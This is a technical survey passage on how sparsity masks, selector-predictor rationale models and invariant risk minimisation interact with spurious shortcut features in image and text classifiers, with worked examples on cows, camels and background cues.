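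In images, covering a larger area amplifies an object's signal. A standard image network relied more on a large object than on a smaller one that predicted the label better. In bird photographs, where the background is the shortcut, removing patches of the background or its colour made the network more accurate on birds in unusual surroundings.

An exact L0 penalty does not depend on a feature's scale, because each feature the mask keeps adds the same amount. An L1 penalty favours amplified features, because a column multiplied by 10 needs only a tenth of the weight and so incurs a tenth of the penalty. Standardising the input columns removes this advantage, but training determines the scale of a network's internal features. A mask trained by gradient descent can also inherit the network's bias towards available features, whichever penalty is used.

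Language models show similar biases. If we fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, to separate Spanish code from English prose, it learns to classify text by language, even when given English code or Spanish prose. Experiments in 2026 gave each of 37 such features a single number for its strength. Classifiers relied on the stronger feature in 92% of held-out pairs after fine-tuning, and in 96.5% for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

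Language was among the strongest features. Whether a passage contained a lie, or flattered the user, was among the weakest. In each pair, the two features matched the label perfectly in training, so a mask could keep either one at the same cost. For the probes, a feature's strength was roughly how far it moved the average activations, which is close to amplification. (This fits with the nearly unbiased linear models of Hermann and colleagues, whose features disagreed often enough for the data to determine the right weights. When two features always agree, the penalty on the probe decides.)

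### Learning the easy cue first

The order in which a network learns features can also keep it from learning the core ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a network with one hidden layer in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a series of d coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two tosses differ, and neither toss predicts it alone. The third toss is a spurious cue that matches the label in all but a fraction q of examples.

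At the start of training, the weights on the cue and on the core pair grow at similar percentage rates, but the cue gets an extra push at each step that is larger by a factor of about √d. The cue soon dominates the predictions. The network then classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, so they change the weights very little, and the weights on the core pair almost stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that if q shrinks fast enough as d grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the cue matches the label and 0% where it doesn't, even after as many training steps as the network would need to learn the core pair without the cue.

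With a constant share of exceptions, the outcome can be better. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network eventually learned the core pair when q was large enough, although it never fully forgot the cue. Some hidden units specialised in the cue and others in the core pair. In a simplified model with one hidden unit, the core pair's weight grows at a rate proportional to

q(1 − q) ln((1 − q)/q)

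once the cue has settled. With 1% exceptions this is about a quarter of the rate with 10%, so rare exceptions take much longer to have an effect.

Under the error-rate cost, the cue alone scores q + λ and the core pair scores 2λ, so the core pair has the lower score whenever λ is below q. With 10% exceptions and λ = 0.05, an exhaustive search would select the core pair. Gradient descent may not, because early in training the cue is useful and the core pair doesn't yet appear to be. A mask trained alongside the network could close the core pair's gates before the network has learned to combine the two features. The proof doesn't cover masks, but it suggests that the best mask and the mask that training finds can be quite different. If λ is above q, the cue is both the best choice under this cost and the easiest to learn.

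### Selection among near-duplicates

When two columns are almost equally good, the one the mask keeps can depend on which photographs happen to be in the training set. Suppose the training photographs are drawn from a source where a background cue is right 78% of the time and the hump is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. An L0 penalty that keeps one column should keep the hump. But in about 29% of training sets of 200 photographs, the background matches the animal more often than the hump does. With 2,000 photographs, the figure is about 6%.

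Random starting weights have a similar effect. In the fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, retraining on the same passages sometimes changed which of two similarly strong features the model used. The hard concrete gates also selected different pixels from run to run, with almost the same accuracy.

Keeping only one of two duplicate features also widens the range of possible errors in deployment. Suppose the label equals a core feature with variance 1, and the cue is an exact copy of that feature in training but independent of it in deployment. A weak L2 penalty gives each a weight of about ½, for a mean squared error of about 0.5 in deployment. A model that keeps only the core feature has an error of 0, and one that keeps only the cue has an error of 2. If the mask is equally likely to keep either one, the average error is 1, twice that of the model that uses both.

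Stability selection is a standard statistical method for detecting such instability. It repeats the selection on many random subsets of the data and keeps the features that appear in a large share of the runs. If two features are near-duplicates and each appears in half of the runs, both can fall below the threshold and be dropped, and the model loses information it needs.

*Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) tries to fix this by ranking the features and then removing the correlations between them in that order. Its guarantee requires every relevant feature to rank above the irrelevant features correlated with it. The paper discusses a ranking based on ridge regression, but in the example where the cue summarises two core features, this method gives the core features larger weights than the cue only if λ is below 0.05. With a larger λ, the cue would rank first and the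 requirement would not be met.

Stability selection can show that the data do not determine the choice between two features, which is a good reason to examine both. It helps less when the spurious cue clearly predicts better in training. In the 85% version of the running example, with 2,000 photographs, the background beats the hump in practically every sample. A procedure that rewards consistent selection would rate the background as highly reliable, because every subset comes from the same photographs of cows on pasture.

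## Masks chosen anew for each image or text

Selector-predictor models compute a new mask for each input, so the area they keep can move with the cow from one photograph to the next. One network, the selector, receives the whole input x and outputs a mask m(x). Another network, the predictor, receives only the features that the mask keeps. Training adjusts both networks to lower

average of loss(predictor(m(x) ⊙ x), y) + λ × size(m(x)).

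Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced this design for text in 2016, and researchers call the words that the mask keeps the rationale. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, use a common form of the size penalty for text:

λ₁ × |share of words kept − target share| + λ₂ × (number of switches between keeping and dropping).

The target share controls the length of the rationale, and counting the switches favours whole phrases over scattered words.

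Words outside the rationale can still affect which words the mask keeps, as with any per-input mask, although researchers often say these words cannot contribute to the prediction.

### Sufficient subsets

We can also look for a small mask after training an ordinary model. Suppose the model gives an image a high probability of belonging to class c. A set of pixels is sufficient if that probability stays above a chosen threshold, say 99%, when we replace all the other pixels with a neutral value. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any of its pixels would lower the probability below the threshold.

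Neither property makes a set meaningful. The whole image is sufficient for any confident prediction, including a wrong one. If the model relies on green, a few green pixels may be a minimal sufficient set for "cow". An image can also have several minimal sufficient sets. If a model predicts "camel" whenever at least two of the hump, horns and muzzle point to a camel, a clear photograph of a camel has three, one for each pair. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, argues that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its features.

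Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for small sets of pixels in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They repeatedly deleted the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction, until 5% of the pixels were left. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network of the time.

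| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 95.2% |
| Complete | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Complete | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The search keeps the pixels that best support the network's own answer, which makes the 94.8% less surprising. Other networks trained on complete images did much worse with the same pixels. A second ResNet18 with different starting weights scored 25.8%, and two other designs scored 29.2% and 27.5%. Four people who tried to classify such images averaged 19.2%, compared with about 94% for people shown complete images.

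Carter and colleagues took the 95.0% in the fourth row as evidence that the selected pixels contain a real statistical pattern. However, the search used the complete image, so the positions of the selected pixels can also reveal the original network's answer. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to any test that trains a new model on selected features. Random positions reveal nothing about the answer, so the 51.3% does show that 5% of the pixels contain a good deal of information. The 44-point difference between the two results could come from more informative pixel values, from the pixels' positions or from both.

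Carter and colleagues also found that hiding a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing made ResNet18 more robust. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, but on blurred and otherwise corrupted images it rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The network also needed more pixels to reach a given confidence. Random hiding therefore makes the network rely on more features, which is the opposite of a size penalty's effect.

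### Passing the answer through the mask

The selector can use the choice of mask as a code for the label. Suppose an image has two pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and the label is "cow" if their colours match and "camel" if they differ. Neither pixel is informative on its own, so a global mask has to keep both, for a penalty of 2λ. A selector can keep only the left pixel for every cow and only the right pixel for every camel. The predictor can then ignore the colours and read the label from which pixel is missing. This makes no errors and reduces the penalty to λ, so the size penalty favours the code. Keeping one pixel for cows and none for camels would lower the average penalty to λ/2.

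Jethani and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal solution keeps at most one feature per example. When the label is uncertain, different masks can represent different probabilities.

They demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits with L2X, an existing selector-predictor method. L2X kept only one of each image's 784 pixels and still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. To check whether the pixels themselves were informative, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on masks that kept each pixel with probability one half, regardless of the image. These masks contain no information about the digit, so EVAL-X could not learn to infer the digit from the choice of pixels. Given the pixels that L2X selected, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing.

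Their fix, REAL-X, trains its predictor the same way as EVAL-X and trains only the selector to choose masks for that predictor. It kept more pixels and scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. They also tested four methods on chest X-rays of enlarged hearts, and two radiologists ranked the selected regions on 50 images. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29.

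The loss used in training can itself favour leakage. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of problems, some selector and predictor that leak information through the mask have a lower loss than the intended pair. A better training algorithm could therefore make leakage more likely.

A selector can also use a feature to choose a mask that leaves that feature out. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart images are the best guide to the patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use troponin to choose between the two kinds of image and then omit troponin from the mask. In three artificial problems of this kind, REAL-X always kept the deciding feature, while the other methods kept it in 24% to 62% of cases.

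The hidden feature could also be a spurious cue. In the 85% version of the running example, the best rule in training uses the background only when the three core cues disagree. At least one core cue always agrees with this rule's prediction. A selector can therefore compute the prediction from all four columns and then keep a single core cue that agrees with it, which the predictor follows. The error rates are the same as for a global mask that keeps all four columns, 8.0% in training and 24.8% in deployment. However, the penalty is λ instead of 4λ, and no mask keeps the background.

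EVAL-X would not detect this selector's flaw. A hump alone suggests a camel, so EVAL-X would predict the selector's answer every time and score 92.0% on the training distribution, more than the 89.6% achievable with the three core cues together. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found a similar weakness in text. It constructed rationales from words that were statistically typical of the model's predicted label, without checking whether the model used those words. These rationales passed the EVAL-X test at every length from 10 to 100 words or word pieces. Training a predictor on random masks stops it from reading an answer encoded in the mask positions, but a selector can still choose evidence to fit an answer it has already computed.

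### Rationales that drift to the wrong words

Liu and colleagues describe a beer review with a positive label for appearance, from which the selector kept only a full stop. Full stops carry no information about beer, but if the selector happens to keep them slightly more often in positive reviews, the predictor can learn to treat them as a positive sign. The selector then lowers the loss by keeping full stops in even more of the positive reviews, which strengthens the pattern. The selection creates this spurious correlation even when the original data contain none.

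To show how easily a predictor learns such patterns, they had a selector keep 10% of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on complete reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment. The first predictor's high accuracy did not extend to held-out reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised accidental patterns. In joint training, the selector would adapt to those patterns.

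Their fix adds a third network, an attacker, which selects words that make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor then learns to assign equal probability to every label when given those words. This raised the overlap between the model's rationales and human ones in each of nine settings on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points on a 100-point scale. Each setting used only one random seed.

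This repair targets correlations that the selector creates, and may not remove those already in the data. Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor will keep using real sentiment words as long as positive words appear at least as often in positive reviews as in negative ones. A spurious word that predicts the label meets the same condition, so by their argument the predictor will keep using it too.

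*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) addresses spurious words in the data. Its selection criterion relies on the idea that removing a spurious feature, like removing noise, doesn't change the probability of the label given the rest of the input, whereas removing a causal feature does. The criterion improved overlap with human rationales by up to 10.4%. The idea fits the earlier example of a cue that merely summarises two core features, but not the 85% background. Removing that column raises the lowest possible training error from 8.0% to 10.4%, so the criterion would keep the background.

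A rationale can also leave out core features. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either half is enough to predict a positive label, so adding the other half barely lowers the loss. They replaced the usual objective with one that favours words that the network's internal representation responds to strongly. This finds more complete rationales, but a network that has learned a spurious word will probably respond strongly to that word too. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) keeps the usual objective, with a target length, and also trains a student model to learn from a teacher model (distillation). The student may inherit any spurious cues the teacher uses.

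### Adding distracting text

If a selector ignores irrelevant text, adding an irrelevant sentence should not change the prediction. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on five tasks by adding one sentence to the beginning or end of each test text, without changing the correct answer. Random words and sentences from Wikipedia lowered scores by only 1–2%. The table shows the results for sentences written to mislead the model, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive beer review. VIB and SPECTRA are rationale models, and the ordinary model uses the complete text.

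| Task | Ordinary model | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Rating a beer's appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Rating a hotel's cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

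The rationale models lost fewer points on four of the five tasks, which Chen and colleagues count as greater robustness. But on SQuAD they started and finished lower, and on MultiRC all three models finished at about the same level. The beer reviews were the only task where both rationale models had a large benefit.

On the hotel reviews, the selectors kept the misleading words. When Chen and colleagues added a sentence calling a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB kept the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". Words like "dirty" and "clean" are usually excellent evidence of how a review rates a hotel's cleanliness, but the selector had not learned to distinguish descriptions of the hotel from descriptions of other things. A smaller mask would not fix this, because the misleading adjective is a single word.

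The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last. Inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalising the selector for keeping them made it more robust, while training it to match human-marked rationales did not. The inserted sentences raised VIB's score on FEVER under attack from 82.6 to 87.0, even though they were nothing like the misleading ones.

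A model's predictions can also stay correct when its rationale changes. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024), adding text made models select meaningless or spurious words without changing their predictions. Neither human-marked rationales nor training on attacked examples reliably prevented this.

### Narrowing the view or hiding what the model used

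Two methods for images use masks in opposite ways. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) gradually narrows the area the model can use. The model computes masks for several layers of an image network, and each mask switches regions of that layer's internal features on or off. Training penalises the difference between the active share of the mask and a target share. It starts with the whole area active and gradually lowers the target to 25% or 35%. The method needs no labels beyond the ordinary image labels.

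*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) hides the image regions that a model already uses. It first trains a network normally, then computes a heat map of how much each part of a training image contributed to the prediction. It covers the parts whose heat is more than two standard deviations above the image's average and trains the network for one more pass through the covered images, so that the network has to use other evidence to predict the same labels.

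The table shows accuracy on the worst group for tests that group images by label and cue, and overall accuracy for the other tests. The Waterbirds task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% or 100% of the training images. In TravelingBirds, the backgrounds also change between training and testing.

| Method | Test | Ordinary network | With the method |
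|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Waterbirds, 100% match (worst group) | 39.6% | 78.1% |
| AIM | Waterbirds, 95% match (worst group) | 81.6% | 92.7% |
| AIM | TravelingBirds | 59.5% | 77.4% |
| MaskTune | Waterbirds, corrected labels (worst group) | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| MaskTune | Hair colour, correlated with gender (worst group) | 47.2% | 78.0% |
| MaskTune | Objects on random backgrounds | 75.6% | 78.6% |

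These results don't show which method is better. Alshami and colleagues used a newer network, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first removed ambiguous images from Waterbirds and corrected wrong labels. That cleaning raised the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from a previously published 60% to 80.8%, a larger gain than MaskTune then added.

The AIM figures are the best of four settings, but all four beat the ordinary network on these three tests. It is less clear that the narrower view caused the gains. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, one setting raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 77.1%, while the share of the heat map that fell on the bird stayed at 57.2%. With the same setting on the 95% version, accuracy rose by 9 points and the share on the bird fell by 5 points. AIM also adds layers to the network, which could account for some of the gain.

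On the 100% version, a small patch of water predicts the label perfectly in training, so the size penalty alone does not favour the bird. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many kinds of bird, so they probably had good bird features from the start. AIM's masks can also leak information, because the network that computes each mask uses a summary of the whole image, and an internal feature located on the bird can contain information from the pixels around it.

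AIM should work best when the core features fit in a compact area and the network can learn them at least as easily as the spurious cue. It should do badly when the cue is small and strong, like the metal token in the pneumonia X-rays, because a narrow mask can keep the token and discard the lungs. MaskTune suits that case because covering the token leaves the lungs visible for the network to learn from.

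MaskTune can help when the network relies on a spurious cue, but it can do harm when the network already uses the right features. In the 85% version of the running example, a strong size penalty selects only the background column, and hiding it makes a model learn the three core cues, with a deployment error of 10.4%. In the 60% version, a moderate penalty already selects the core cues, and hiding them leaves only the background, which is useless in deployment. MaskTune limits this damage by training on the covered images only briefly and at a low learning rate, so that the network does not forget what it learned. MaskTune also cannot hide a cue that is spread over the whole image, such as a slight colour shift from a particular camera, as Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge.

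An engineer who doesn't know whether the original network relies on the animal or the pasture can keep the networks from both before and after the extra training. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues multiply the two networks' probabilities and decline to answer when the product is low. If one network relies on pasture and the other on the animal, they will disagree about a cow on a beach, and the system can pass the photograph to a person. On CIFAR-10, declining about 10% of the images lowered the error rate on the rest from 9.0% to 4.7%, about the same as the best earlier method. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so this experiment doesn't measure how often the two networks would disagree when a spurious cue fails.

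## Adding data from several environments

Suppose the photographs of cows and camels come from two countries. The background points to the right animal in 80% of the photographs from the first country and 90% of those from the second, while each core cue, such as the hump, is right 80% of the time in both. If we pool the photographs, the background is right 85% of the time and looks like the most predictive feature. If we keep the two collections apart, we can see that the background's relation to the label varies, while the hump's is invariant, meaning that it stays the same across environments.

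Arjovsky and colleagues, who used the same two percentages in their thought experiment about pasture, point out that engineers usually discard this information. The engineers shuffle data from all sources together before splitting it into training and test sets, which hides how the sources differ.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), treats a model as two parts: a function Φ that computes internal features, and a final layer w that turns them into a prediction. Let Rₑ be the loss in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that

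minimise R₁(w, Φ) + R₂(w, Φ) + …, where w is the best final layer for Φ in every environment.

Checking this condition exactly would mean refitting the final layer in each environment after every change to Φ. The practical version replaces the condition with a penalty. It multiplies the output of the whole model f by a single number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

the sum over environments of Rₑ(f) + ρ × (slope of Rₑ(w × f) at w = 1)².

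If the slope is not 0 in some environment, scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss there, so f is not the best model for that environment. The factor ρ sets the strength of this invariance penalty.

In the two-country example, let the label be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, code each column the same way, and use squared error as the loss. A model that uses only the background predicts some multiple of that column. The best multiple is 0.6 in the first country and 0.8 in the second, so ordinary training on both gives 0.7. The slopes are then +0.14 and −0.14, and the penalty is 0.039ρ. For the hump, the best multiple is 0.6 in both countries, so the penalty is 0. Before the penalty is added, the background has the lower total loss, 1.02 compared with 1.28. With the penalty, the hump has the lower total once ρ exceeds about 6.8.

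On Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, where ordinary training reached 17.1%. A model that ignores colour can be expected to reach at most 75% on this task.

However, a single number w is a weak check when the model combines several columns. For example, one rule gives each of the three core cues a weight of 0.278 and the background a weight of 0.319. Both slopes are 0, so the rule receives no penalty, and its total loss is 0.55, compared with 0.74 for the best rule that uses only the core cues. Yet it makes the same predictions as the model that ordinary training finds, which is wrong 24.8% of the time in deployment. Adding countries that differ only in how often the background matches the animal would not help, because the slope is 0 however often they match.

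*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can fail on variants of the coloured digits. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training on coloured digits with two ways of dividing the data into environments, although a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

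A stricter check tests each weight separately. If a linear model uses the three core cues and the background, the best weight for the background is 0.29 in the first country and 0.50 in the second. If it uses only the core cues, the best weights are the same in both. The check has to ignore the columns that the mask removes. Otherwise, a mask that keeps only the core cues would do worse on the check, because adding the background would lower the loss in both countries.

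### When the model can fit everything

Suppose we have only 50 photographs from each country. The table has 104 columns, so a linear model has more weights than there are photographs and can almost certainly match all 100 labels exactly. Its loss is then 0 in both countries. No other weights could do better in either country, so the invariance penalty is also 0, however strictly we check it. The model doesn't need the core cues to do this, because the background and the coin tosses make up 101 columns. A model that uses only the three core cues still makes errors, so IRM selects the one that has memorised the photographs.

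In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved this for linear models with more features than training examples. The result holds however the environments differ, so better environments do not solve the problem.

Their experiments suggest that neural networks have the same problem. On 20,000 coloured digits, widening the network's hidden layers from 160 to 640 units lowered IRM's test accuracy from 62.4% to 36.8%. A network trained without the colour cue improved from 67.3% to 71.6% over the same range. In a version with ten digits and ten colours, widening the layers from 64 to 640 units raised IRM's training accuracy from 77.0% to 89.8%, while its test accuracy peaked at 65.0% and then fell to 57.5%. We would expect this if the larger networks were memorising their training images.

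### Limiting the number of features

A limit on the number of features prevents this kind of memorisation. A model that uses only three columns can't fit 100 noisy labels exactly, so the loss stays above 0 and the invariance penalty can still affect training. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine IRM with a mask that keeps at most K entries throughout training.

To analyse the method, they define the penalty for a set of features as the extra loss from having to share one set of weights:

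sum over environments of (loss with the shared weights − loss with the best weights for that environment).

With unlimited photographs from the two countries, the three core cues have a total loss of 0.744 and no penalty. Adding the background lowers the loss to 0.548 but adds a penalty of 0.0166ρ. When ρ is above about 12, the core cues alone do better than any set that includes the background. As before, even a tiny size penalty removes the coin tosses, which leaves exactly the three core cues. No size penalty could select that set on its own when the background was right 85% of the time.

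With limited data, a wrong set of features may look better than the right one by chance. Zhou and colleagues claimed that this becomes unlikely once the number of examples per environment exceeds a constant plus a multiple of log(d/δ), where d is the total number of features and δ is the accepted risk of failure. But Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found an error in the proof. The proof has to bound how far the loss measured on a limited sample can be from the true loss, for every candidate set. The formula it uses does not hold for every set of features, and it leaves out a term that arises when a linear rule on those features does not describe the label correctly.

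In Du and Banerjee's corrected version, the right set has the lowest loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each environment has at least

C × (a polynomial in k) × log(E × d / δ)

examples. Here k is the number of core features, E is the number of environments and C is a constant that depends on the data. With two environments and δ at 1%, going from 104 columns to 10,400 multiplies the requirement by only about 1.5. The constant hides one condition, though. In Zhou and colleagues' original model, every spurious feature follows the label equally strongly, so adding more of them adds to their combined strength, and the bounds again depend on the number of features. The growth is logarithmic if that combined strength stays fixed.

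This guarantee applies to a search through all sets of k features, which is impractical for large d. Du and Banerjee also proved that iterative hard thresholding, applied to IRM's gradient penalty, comes close to the best weights on the core features, again using a number of examples that grows with log d.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both analyses assume that the core features have the same linear relation to the label in every environment, and that the number of core features is known. If the limit is too low, the mask must drop some core features, and if it is far too high, memorisation becomes possible again. In practice, Du and Banerjee tune the limit, and found that small changes to it had little effect on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also report that their method was not sensitive to it. As with the penalty strength, the held-out data for tuning should come from an environment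 not used in training.

The other main assumption is that the reliability of spurious cues varies across environments. In the analyses, each cue equals the label plus noise, and the amount of noise must differ between environments. If the background were right 85% of the time in both countries, the data would not distinguish it from a slightly better core cue. Zhou and colleagues require this variation for every spurious feature, so their guarantee does not cover a data set in which even one spurious cue is equally reliable everywhere.

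Small differences between environments are also a problem. If the background were right 84% of the time in one country and 86% in the other, the penalty for using it alone would be 25 times smaller than with 80% and 90%. With 200 photographs from each country, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, large enough to hide a true difference of two points.

Two environments can be enough if these assumptions hold. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem covers a harder case, in which the model sees only mixtures of the core and spurious features. For a linear Φ that turns d inputs into r independent sums, the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments, or at least 136 for 104 inputs and three sums. They call this pessimistic because two environments often sufficed in their experiments.

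### Sparsity alone and sparsity with IRM

Both papers tested whether the mask helps without IRM. Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR task joins a small photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is a spurious cue that matches the label in most training images. The cue in the ten-colour digits is colour, and a third task places objects on coloured backgrounds. The oracle in the last row is a model trained without the spurious cue. All figures are test accuracy in per cent.

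| Method | MNIST-CIFAR (Du and Banerjee) | Ten-colour digits (Du and Banerjee) | MNIST-CIFAR (Zhou and colleagues) | Objects on colours (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.9 | 28.3 | 39.5 | 51.6 |
| Sparsity alone | 44.8 | 29.2 | 40.1 | 54.4 |
| IRM alone | 52.9 | 58.9 | 51.3 | 72.5 |
| IRM with Zhou and colleagues' mask | 57.3 | 65.2 | 63.9 | 87.4 |
| IRM with hard thresholding | 62.4 | 63.0 | not tested | not tested |
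| Oracle | 77.9 | 71.4 | 83.7 | 87.9 |

Sparsity alone gained at most 2.8 points, while adding it to IRM gained between 4 and 15 points. The digit tasks resemble the 85% version of the running example. In Zhou and colleagues' ten-colour digits, 20% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matches the label about 80% of the time. The colour matches the label in 99.9% of images in one training environment and 70% in the other, or about 85% overall. A size penalty therefore does not favour shape over colour.

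Neither way of adding sparsity to IRM is clearly better. Hard thresholding did better on MNIST-CIFAR, and the older mask did slightly better on the ten-colour digits. Thresholding was faster, adding 4% to ordinary training time on MNIST-CIFAR, compared with 23% for the mask.

On MNIST-CIFAR, Du and Banerjee's sparse methods removed only 12% of the weights. Zhou and colleagues argue that sparsity helps because the remaining network is too small to hold all the spurious and random features, but this is hard to believe of a network that keeps 88% of its weights. Thresholding also reduced the total size of the last layer's weights from 18.7 with IRM alone to 9.1, so shrinkage may account for some of the gain. Zhou and colleagues' theory concerns a mask on features, but their experiments mask individual weights, and Du and Banerjee point out that the features such a network produces need not be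 sparse. Du and Banerjee put their constraint on the last layer instead.

To check directly whether the colour was gone, Zhou and colleagues froze networks trained on the two-colour digits and trained a second network to predict an image's colour from their internal features. It was right 89.2% of the time with features from IRM and 50.0% with features from their sparse version, which is no better than guessing. Combining the mask with IRM therefore removed the cue, at least in this task.

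### Invariant subnetworks

Another approach starts from a network that has already learned the cue. In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) proposed that such a network contains a smaller subnetwork that would do well under new conditions. They train the full network, learn a mask that picks out a subnetwork, then retrain the subnetwork from the original starting weights. They can learn the mask with the ordinary loss or the IRM loss.

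Zhou and colleagues object that the full network may have ignored the core features by the time the search begins, and that the mask will then discard the parts that could have learned them. In their tests on objects with coloured backgrounds, IRM scored 58.4% with this search and 72.5% without it.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) try to target spurious features more directly in *SFP*. They argue that a network learns images containing a spurious cue fastest, so an image with an unusually low loss during training probably contains one. Their method penalises the network's internal features on those images, which weakens the parts of the network that respond to the cue.

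They tested both methods without IRM on three data sets. In some training images the background always matched the label, and in the rest it was random. The second column gives how often the background alone would predict the label, calculated from the proportions of matched and random backgrounds, assuming two environments of equal size. The third column gives the test accuracy of a model trained only on images with random backgrounds.

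| Data set | Background alone | Trained on random backgrounds | Ordinary training | Subnetwork search | SFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on colours | 73% | 94.0% | 62.2% | 81.0% | 84.3% |
| Objects on colours | 73% | 75.8% | 59.2% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
| Objects on real scenes | 82% | 45.5% | 27.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |

Here the subnetwork search gained almost 19 points on the digits without IRM. The digit's shape was a much better predictor than the colour, so shrinking the network favoured keeping the shape. With objects on colours, the object and the colour predicted about equally well, and the gain was small. With real scenes, the background was the better predictor and the search gained nothing. Three data sets are too few to prove this pattern, but it matches the calculations for the weak and strong background cues.

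Wang and colleagues describe the search as relying on data from the deployment conditions, which would give it an advantage in the comparison. However, Zhang and colleagues used such data only to show that a good subnetwork exists and in an "oracle" version of their method.

### Landmines, brain scans and recommendations

Outside benchmarks, data is rarely already divided into environments. In *RELand*, Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023) predicted where deminers in Colombia would find landmines. They divided the land into squares 500 metres wide, described each by 70 features such as altitude, distance to coca crops and past landmine events, and applied one global mask to the features. Past events nearby are a strong predictor, but a model that relies on them misses mines in places without records.

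To discourage this, they split the training squares into an "easy" environment, where the presence of mines agreed with the records of past events nearby, and a "hard" one, where it did not. This split guarantees that the cue varies between environments, but someone has to identify the suspect cue first. They then tested each model on municipalities left out of training. The table gives the AUC on a scale of 0 to 100 and the average number of safe squares that a model ranked above a mined square.

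| Model | AUC | Safe squares ranked above a mined one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.3 | 198 |
| Network with IRM | 94.2 | 107 |
| Network with IRM and the mask (RELand) | 92.9 | 132 |

The improvement came from IRM. The mask, which was meant to show deminers which features mattered, made predictions slightly worse. In a different part of the country, however, the masked model had a slightly higher AUC than IRM alone (93.7 compared with 91.8).

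In medical imaging, each hospital or scanner can naturally serve as an environment. *SpaRG* (González, Miraoui and colleagues, 2024) masks the connections between brain regions in scans used to predict a person's sex. It uses labelled scans from 18 sites and a few unlabelled ones from two more. A second network, trained alongside the classifier, reconstructs the masked scans from all the sites. Connections that differ between sites are hard to reconstruct, so the mask tends to drop them. *SpaRG* therefore uses variation in the connections themselves, whereas IRM uses variation in their relation to the label.

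The benefit is uncertain. With the brain divided into 1,024 regions, this method was 82.8% accurate at the two new sites, compared with 81.8% for a similar classifier without a mask and 84.7% for a lasso penalty, which used no unlabelled scans. With 64 regions, the method scored 85.17% and the lasso 14.83%. These last two figures are weak evidence for the mask. They add up to exactly 100% and recur for other models, which may mean that some models predicted the same label for everyone.

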